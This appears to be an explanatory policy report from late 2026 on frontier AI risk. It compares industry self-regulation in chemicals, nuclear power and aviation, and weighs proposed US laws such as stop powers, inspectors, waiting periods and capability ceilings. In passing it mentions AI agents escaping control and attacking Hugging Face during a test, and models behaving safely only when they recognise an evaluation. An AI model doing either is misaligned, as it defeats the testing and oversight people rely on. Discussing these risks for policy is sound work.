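Employees can see how unreleased models behave, how managers respond to warnings and whether leaders say the same things in private as in public. Coxon wrote that many executives sound calmer in the press than among colleagues. If so, their public warnings are not just advertising for a powerful product. METR's review of Anthropic found that material withheld from the public made the company's monitoring look worse. But working at an AI company doesn't give employees special knowledge of how a court would interpret a statute, and it does little to settle whether a future model would cause human extinction.

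People who resign in public are not a fair sample of employees, since those who are satisfied with their company's precautions rarely say so publicly. But people who think the work is too dangerous may never join, which would make employees less worried as a group. Anthropic's reputation attracts recruits who care about safety, so opinion there may differ from opinion at Meta or xAI. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, with a high response rate, would be much better evidence than a few resignations.

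Coxon's financial interests also complicate his testimony. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, but he still has equity in OpenAI. His critics see the resignation as part of a plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon said he decided alone and then sought advice from people in the AI safety community, who spread his statements. Their help explains why so many people heard the warning, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true. Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but he could still be wrong.

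The law may also affect what the public hears. California's AI law would not have protected Coxon or Robinson for warning the public instead of officials or a manager. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whether or not the researchers deserved to be dismissed, other employees may conclude that a general warning is safer than a specific one, which outsiders could check.

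On 18 November, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, outsiders called it "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

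The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want faster development, which makes it harder to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. But they may have signed for very different reasons, and nobody counted the people who declined. Anyone can check the February policy change without trusting the signatories. Whether that change makes Anthropic "unsafe" depends on the standard, and a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be unsafe.

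### The case for resilience

Some researchers accept that AI is powerful but doubt that restricting models should be the priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

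Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital can fix software flaws and practise working without computers, and a company that makes DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. These measures have a large advantage in a race between AI developers because they work even if a developer ignores every rule. Once a flaw is fixed, it cannot be exploited by an escaped American AI agent, a Chinese model or a criminal using an open-weight model.

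The incidents of 2026 partly support this view. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the attack on it and a spam filter caught the false police tip, but the Australian government did not notice the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it.

The argument's main weakness is that some dangers can arise before society widely adopts AI. A hospital may take years to change how it works, but a developer can use a new model in its own research the same day. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though no one there had chosen to use them. Slow adoption may therefore limit job losses more than loss of control. An engineered disease could also spread faster than a country could produce a vaccine. Resilience and restrictions can support each other, since a slower race gives hospitals and governments more time to prepare.

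The Trump administration also thinks that new restrictions are mostly unnecessary, but for a different reason. Hindustan Times reports that Trump said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed, and his accord leaves routine checks to the companies. The government got Anthropic's Fable off the market within days in June, and developers have since paused training and published embarrassing incidents without a clear legal duty to. But a president can act only on what officials know, and companies have taken weeks to notice some incidents. This protection could also change with the next election.

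Amodei signed the accord but still wants compulsory rules, so the signatures do not show that the industry considers self-policing sufficient. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who also signed, is closer to the administration's view. He admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to the companies in the race, so Huang has at least as much financial interest in the question as the people he criticises.

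### What voters were asked

In an NBC News poll of voters in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 23% said AI and data centres were a "crucial" factor in their vote for the House of Representatives, and another 33% said they were a "major" one. The combined 56% was the lowest for any of the five issues in the poll, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

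The question combined two subjects, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about extinction could give the same answer. Other exit-poll questions were about data centres alone. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 76% of voters in the NBC poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good. That finding is closer to a judgement on the technology, but the harm could refer to jobs, schools or misinformation.

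*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, in Talking Points Memo, describes an August survey that asked 1,000 American adults to explain their views on local data centres in their own words. Sixty-five per cent opposed having one built in their community. The environment was the most common concern, at 28%, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. One person in that last group wanted AI "better regulated" and "proven safe" before large-scale use.

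Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. That is reasonable if it means a politician can now win votes by regulating the industry. The polls offer less support for any particular safety law, because no question described one or asked whether present safeguards were enough. Few voters could be expected to know that SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model. But how much danger to accept in return for AI's benefits is partly a question of values, and experts have no better claim to make that value judgment than the people who would bear the risk.

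## How self-regulation has worked in other dangerous industries

Experts disagree about whether AI companies can regulate themselves. In other dangerous industries, chemical makers, nuclear utilities and aircraft manufacturers have all done some of their own safety regulation, with very different results.

### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989, American manufacturers created Responsible Care, a programme that every member of their main trade association had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. AI developers similarly set their own thresholds in their safety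 frameworks. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

The study used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must send to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and allowed for each firm's size and type of production. Firms that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about two.

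Members also improved more slowly on another measure, which compared each firm with similar ones, but this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. Their study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' progress, and weaker evidence that the program slowed them down.

A firm might join because it finds pollution hard to cut, which would make the programme look worse than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) corrects for this partly by using the characteristics of a firm's other plants. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to that plant's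 own pollution.

The published study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-members. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The earlier version used fewer plants and found either no change on average or a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution relative to plant size. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

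King and Lenox argue that membership acted as a smokescreen, because outsiders could not tell which members were making improvements. A careless company could therefore share in the programme's good name without paying for any. The association was also trying to protect the industry's reputation, which it could do through publicity as well as by cutting pollution.

The programme's one apparent success was in reducing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced them by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

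A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. Companies will use shared advice to prevent something they already want to avoid. This fits Trout's argument that AI companies have much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how INPO worked.

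INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the site and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown. This put direct pressure on the executives, who controlled the budgets.

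A poor grade also cost money. The utilities insured their plants through a company they jointly owned, which saw INPO's grades and charged less to insure safer plants. The insurer would have considered withdrawing cover from any utility that left INPO. Federal law gave the utilities another reason to watch each other, because if an accident caused more damage than the plant's own insurance covered, the operators of all the other large reactors had to help pay, up to a limit.

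INPO also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The utility's response did not satisfy them, and the regulator eventually ordered a shutdown. INPO then condemned the utility's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Even with these powers, it took more than three years to replace the plant's management.

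Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving none for comparison, and government rules were changing too. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

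The utilities also had an advantage that AI companies lack. King and Lenox point out that government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs was unlikely to lose its customers to a rival.

### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows the danger of letting a company check its own product while a competitor is gaining on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. This can be safe. The Deepwater Horizon commission called a similar arrangement a good example of government and industry sharing experts. Major aviation accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though airlines were flying at least ten times as much.

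The same year the commission praised the practice, Boeing decided to build the 737 MAX, an old design with larger engines. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

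The main decisions come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | Airbus launches the A320neo, which promises up to 15% better fuel efficiency. |
| January 2011 | The head of Boeing's airliner division says it will probably design a new plane instead of putting new engines on the 737. |
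| Spring 2011 | American Airlines tells Boeing that it is about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing changes its mind. New engines would cost about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new plane. |
| 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume four seconds. |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid more certification work and pilot training. An employee acting for the FAA agrees. |
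| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS. Hours later, the FAA lets Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the change. |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the plane. |

Boeing did not tell the FAA about the ten-second result. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they perceived "undue pressure". The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

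The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but other investigators also found serious problems. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, but that weaknesses in it led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests during the plane's recertification after the crashes.

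The House committee that investigated Boeing had about 600,000 pages of records, including the kind of internal messages that outsiders have not seen from AI companies. The records showed that managers cut 2,000 hours of avionics testing to save money and rejected a backup measure of airspeed, partly because it might have required simulator training. Boeing's engineers might have made the same mistakes without competition from Airbus, but the records are much stronger evidence that commercial pressure weakened safety work than any AI incident of 2026 provides.

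### Treaties with and without inspectors

Rival states have no regulator above them, but they can inspect each other. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side's inspectors counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction, made short-notice visits and kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

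The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but had no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

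The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were still working on them in secret. Without inspections, even real restraint by one side may not reassure the other, which is the assurance problem from the formal models.

The contrast overstates what inspection alone achieved. Missiles are easier to count than microbes, and states probably accept inspectors more readily when they already intend to comply. The INF Treaty also failed in the end. Its inspections stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

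### What separated success from failure

| Case | Who checked | What a bad result could bring | Competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company checked itself | Expulsion, which the association never used | Between manufacturers | Pollution no better than at non-members, but fewer accidents |
| INPO | Its own staff and engineers from other utilities | Higher premiums, dismissal of executives, closure | Little | Large safety improvements, with uncertain cause |
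| Boeing 737 MAX | Largely Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Refusal of certification, if the FAA knew | Intense, with Airbus | Two crashes |
| INF Treaty | Inspectors from the rival state | The other side's withdrawal | Military | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspectors | Little, without proof | Military | A secret Soviet programme |

The INF Treaty worked for years between enemies, so competition did not make restraint impossible. But those checking compliance needed access, a reason to find faults and a way to penalize them. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The FAA was an outsider that could refuse certification, but it was badly informed. The chemical association was better placed to learn what its members were doing, but it was not an outsider and did not punish them. In 2005, Responsible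 Care began requiring independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

Offshore drilling offers a rare comparison of similar companies under different rules. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The Deepwater Horizon commission attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. American regulators relied on standards from the industry's main lobbying group, and an industry representative told the commission that these had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". Sea conditions and the type of drilling may also have differed, but differences between the companies are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

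### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI has a clear advantage over the chemical industry because its frontier developers are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. The developers also share a reputation, so a disaster at one would hurt them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this kind of shared risk as the reason utilities accepted INPO.

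Most of the other differences make self-regulation harder. AI companies compete for the same customers, so they are more like Boeing than a utility. They may refuse to show their methods to inspectors from rival companies, and an American regulator foresaw the same problem for an oil-industry version of INPO. They have no jointly owned insurer that raises premiums for careless members, and American law gives no AI regulator the power to close a project as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. The auditors in the White House accord would report to a committee of each company's own board.

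Inspections like INPO's could also be too slow for AI. INPO inspected a small number of known designs at fixed sites, and some members challenged its authority for the first five years, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 within seven weeks of each other. A two-year inspection cycle would miss several generations of models, and an inspectorate that took five years to establish its authority might do so too late.

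AI safety is also harder to measure than emissions or weapons. King and Lenox could detect the failure of Responsible Care because factories had to report their emissions in pounds, and inspectors under the INF Treaty could count missiles. An inspector with full access to an AI company might still be unable to tell whether a model was safe or had only behaved safely because it recognised the test. In that case, Responsible Care would be a better guide than INPO to how AI self-regulation would work, because companies could meet every procedural requirement while the danger grew.

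Finally, most of these reforms followed a disaster that the industry survived. The US Navy created its submarine safety system within 54 days of losing the USS *Thresher* and 129 people in 1963, and the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under that system since. Industries do not always learn the right lesson in time, even from an accident they survive. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX after its first crash, and after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989, oil companies made shipping safer but did too little to prepare for a blowout in deep water. If the first serious loss of control over AI were irreversible, it would be too late for reforms like these.

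Three Mile Island was a contained accident, but it still transformed the nuclear industry. Afterward, utilities accepted inspectors whose findings could raise their costs and close their plants. Optimists think the AI incidents of 2026 could have a similar effect, since they alarmed governments without injuring anyone. So far, though, AI companies have mostly changed their own procedures and promised access to outsiders who cannot stop them.

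## Which further protections are proposed and what speaks for and against them

In the United States, no official has clear legal authority to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using one internally. Several proposals would create that authority. Others would subject companies to inspection, slow development, make developers pay for the risks they take, or limit the race between countries. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of them.

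### The power to stop a model

In June 2026, Amodei proposed regulating the most advanced models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers might work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

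By 30 November, Amodei wanted the power to apply much earlier in a model's life. His second essay sets out five principles for a federal law, which Mynavi News summarises:

1. Developers must assess a model's risks before they start training it, use it internally or release it, and must make serious incidents public.
2. A government agency, or a third party it has authorised, must test and audit the models. If the risk is unacceptable, officials can stop training, internal use or release.
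3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model must wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to build its successor, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. Officials can block a model that reaches a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

The company in the earlier example finishes a model with expert knowledge of biological weapons on 1 February 2027 and keeps it for internal use. Officials could stop that use under the November plan, but could not have done so under the June plan.

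A Senate draft is closer to the June plan. In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a block in federal court. They would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

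The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Together they could keep a model out of use for up to 135 days, or longer if the secretary made a fresh finding. Violations could cost $10 million each per day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

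The bill could be weaker in a race because it counts help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Once a rival had released a model that gave the same help, a company might argue that its own model no longer posed a catastrophic risk under the bill. Meta's 2025 framework had the same problem.

Critics also worry about the officials who would hold this power. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulator, as Freedom Bunker reported. This fear is reasonable, given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it. The secretary would have to justify each order at a hearing and send Congress a copy, and the company could go to court. Other federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on the same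 grounds. These checks guard against a secretary who uses the power unfairly, but not against one who never uses it because the president wants American companies to go faster.

Any such law must also specify who has to prove what. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue as before with official approval, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

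If they are right about the science, whether a model can be used depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act puts it on the secretary, so a model that nobody understands could stay in use. If developers had to prove safety instead, officials would have to block that model, and licensing would work much like a ban. In October, METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low but that the evidence was inadequate. A strict licensing agency could hardly have approved the models on that evidence, even though it would hardly have been enough for the secretary to stop them.

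The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, yet it might not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. A kill switch also would not work for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot turn off copies on other people's computers.

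### Inspectors with access

Officials with the power to stop a danger need to learn of it in time to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including those they use only internally. They would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and pass a yearly audit. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

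The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would need to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" as well as undergo an audit. The organisation's staff could see unredacted records at any time. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

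This is close to Amodei's idea of embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has begun to try. METR's reviews and some of the formal models support this kind of access. The main objection is that inspectors may go easy on a company that pays them. Under the bill, the government would license the inspectors, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on their independence. An agency could better protect that independence by assigning inspectors to companies and paying them from a common fee.

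The bill's standard for judging safety is weaker than its inspection rules. Under that standard, precautions are acceptable if a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Suppose a model had a 10% chance of causing a million deaths. At the Department of Transportation's value of $13 million per life, the expected loss would be $1.3 trillion. A developer that anticipated $2 trillion in benefits could argue that its model passed.

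Sacks's charge of regulatory capture applies most directly to rules like these, because large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones. But the bill's heavier duties apply only to developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and such companies can probably afford an audit.

Established companies could also use their influence over the process to keep the rules weak. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the bill would have pre-empted some state laws and allowed the government to block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. A month later, Amodei asked for nearly the opposite. Bullock agreed with much of the essay but predicted that Anthropic would continue to oppose strong laws.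 Congress could test that prediction by writing Amodei's five principles into a bill and seeing whether Anthropic's lobbyists support it.

Inspection rules can also become outdated quickly. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its summary mentions a power to raise that threshold but none to lower it. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, dangerous models could fall below the threshold. Anthropic's June framework starts at 10²⁵ operations, calls for a review at least once a year and would eventually replace computing power with capability measures, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That is a better design, but it depends on tests, and a model might recognise that it is being tested.

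### State laws as a bargaining chip

In its original form, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI.

Technology companies want a single national rulebook more than almost anything else in these negotiations. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 AI bills that states introduced in 2025. That number of bills is a serious burden for a company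 selling ordinary AI products in 50 states, but it is a weak argument for overriding state laws on catastrophic risk, where developers face three laws with nearly the same design.

Lawmakers who want safety rules can offer pre-emption of state laws in return. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, combined audits every six months with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

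Replacing the current state laws with a federal power to stop a model could be a good trade, since none of the state laws can stop one. The greater drawback would come later if the federal law proved too weak, because states could not strengthen it and Congress might take years to do so.

On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the bill that would change its limit on state laws to a "floor", overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. Amodei and Lieu also want a floor. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide which law is more protective. A state law might have a shorter reporting deadline than the federal one but smaller fines. Trahan had not released the new text by the end of November, and Obernolte may not support it. A floor would also leave companies subject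 to many of the differing state laws they hoped to escape, giving them less reason to accept the rest of the bill.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would do

Audits don't change companies' incentive to hurry. Amodei's fourth principle addresses speed directly by delaying the use of a new model to build a better one. He compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Researchers would use the time to study the model, which could still be used for safety and security work.

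Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January 2027 and, with that model's help, would finish the next one on 1 July. If the company has to wait W days before using the new model, its researchers can keep using the previous one in the meantime. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the previous one, the wait delays the next model by W(1 − 1/r) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Successor with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
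|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster than with the old one | 1 July | 6 July | 9 July |
| Twice as fast | 1 July | 31 July | 15 August |
| Ten times as fast | 1 July | 24 August | 20 September |
| No progress without the new model | 1 July | 30 August | 29 September |

The wait therefore burdens developers little when AI contributes little to their research, and more as they come to depend on it. This is useful in a rule against recursive self-improvement, because the danger also grows with that dependence.

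A 90-day wait would not prevent an acceleration, however. Suppose every new model doubles the speed of research and the company is never held back by a shortage of computing power. Without a wait, the fourth successor would arrive on 6 December 2027. A 90-day wait would delay it to 12 May 2028, but the company would have built it in only 45 days. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly criticized Amodei's plan, saying that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the initial length.

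Companies could also find ways around the rule. A developer might improve a model in many small steps, none of them a large advance, or do research with a version whose training it had not officially finished. An embedded evaluator could notice this, but only if the law clearly defined "large advance" and when training is finished.

Chinese developers would not have to wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets an American company back 45 days per model. A six-month lead would then last for about four models, or two and a half years, if Chinese developers kept up their present pace. Amodei proposes slowing them by other means, and thezvi lists three chip-control bills that he supports. The calculation suggests that American companies could wait before each release and stay ahead for a while, but not indefinitely without an agreement with China.

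Delaying a better model also delays its benefits, which might include a cure for a disease. In medicine, the loss is probably smaller than it sounds. Amodei wrote in June that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, so a 45-day delay to a model would add less than 2% to that time. The loss would be greater in fields where people can use a discovery immediately, such as software repair.

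### A shared ceiling on capability

OpenAI's leaders prefer a limit on capability to a limit on timing. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would stop at each of a series of thresholds and continue only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. To pass the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor the models.

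The main measure would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. To calculate it, a tester records the probability p that the model gave each actual next word, averages −ln p over the text, and raises e to that power. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI has published its perplexity scores over time, even though competitors can learn from them.

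A shared ceiling on model capability could reduce the pressure to race more than a waiting period would. Once several companies had reached the ceiling, none could gain by making a more capable model, so each could spend time on safety without falling behind. The ceiling would also put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the FRONTIER Act puts it on the government.

The proposal is still vague about what would make it binding. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar suggestion on 22 November without saying what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity is also an incomplete measure, because reinforcement learning can make a model a much better hacker without making it better at predicting text. Developers normally want good scores, but under a ceiling they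 would gain by making a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside perplexity, which would do more to detect skills that perplexity misses than to stop developers from hiding them.

### Liability, insurance and permission to cooperate

Rules on speed need inspectors to enforce them, while liability relies on companies' own interest in avoiding damages. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such laws would have made it easier for Hugging Face to claim damages, but they would do less about a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth.

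Compulsory insurance could help with that gap because a company pays the premium before any disaster. Suppose the law required cover of $100 billion and an insurer put the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. The premium would be at least $1 billion a year. A developer that convinced the insurer it had halved the risk would save $500 million a year, which would pay for a lot of safety work.

Insurance can also make companies careless, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout's 2025 paper on regulation by insurance argues that the outcome depends largely on whether the insurer has the skill and incentive to inspect the companies it covers, and that frontier AI needs a law to create those conditions. The law would require cover for catastrophes in particular, encourage a specialised insurer or one that the developers own jointly, and stop a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

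Insurers would struggle to set the right premium. If the insurer put the yearly risk at 0.01% instead of 1%, the premium in the example would fall to $10 million, which a frontier developer would barely notice. Nobody has the data to tell which estimate is right, and insurers competing for customers would be tempted to use the lower one. Joint ownership by the developers would reduce that temptation, because each would have to help pay for its rivals' disasters. No insurer could pay for millions of deaths, however, so insurance is better suited to the accidents that might come before a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act does not require insurance.

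Companies might also slow down together if the law let them. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Sharing safety tests or warnings about an attack carries much less legal risk. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed amending the defence bill to address collaboration against "AI security risks". Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, takes its definition of the antitrust laws from a 2015 act that lets companies exchange warnings about cyber threats. Permission to collaborate against security risks would not necessarily extend to a joint slowdown.

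A broader exemption might protect a cartel, because companies that meet to agree on safety limits could also agree to keep prices high or newcomers out. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the companies to publish every agreement, barring them from discussing prices, and making the exemption expire. A safety limit set by law would avoid the problem, because companies would not have to agree on anything with each other.

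### Agreements that a rival state could check

All these proposals would mainly bind companies that operate in the United States. To address the race between countries, Amodei wants the US government to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping US export controls. Hassabis went further in 2025, suggesting an international research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. China's reluctance to let foreign inspectors examine its companies' models is an obstacle.

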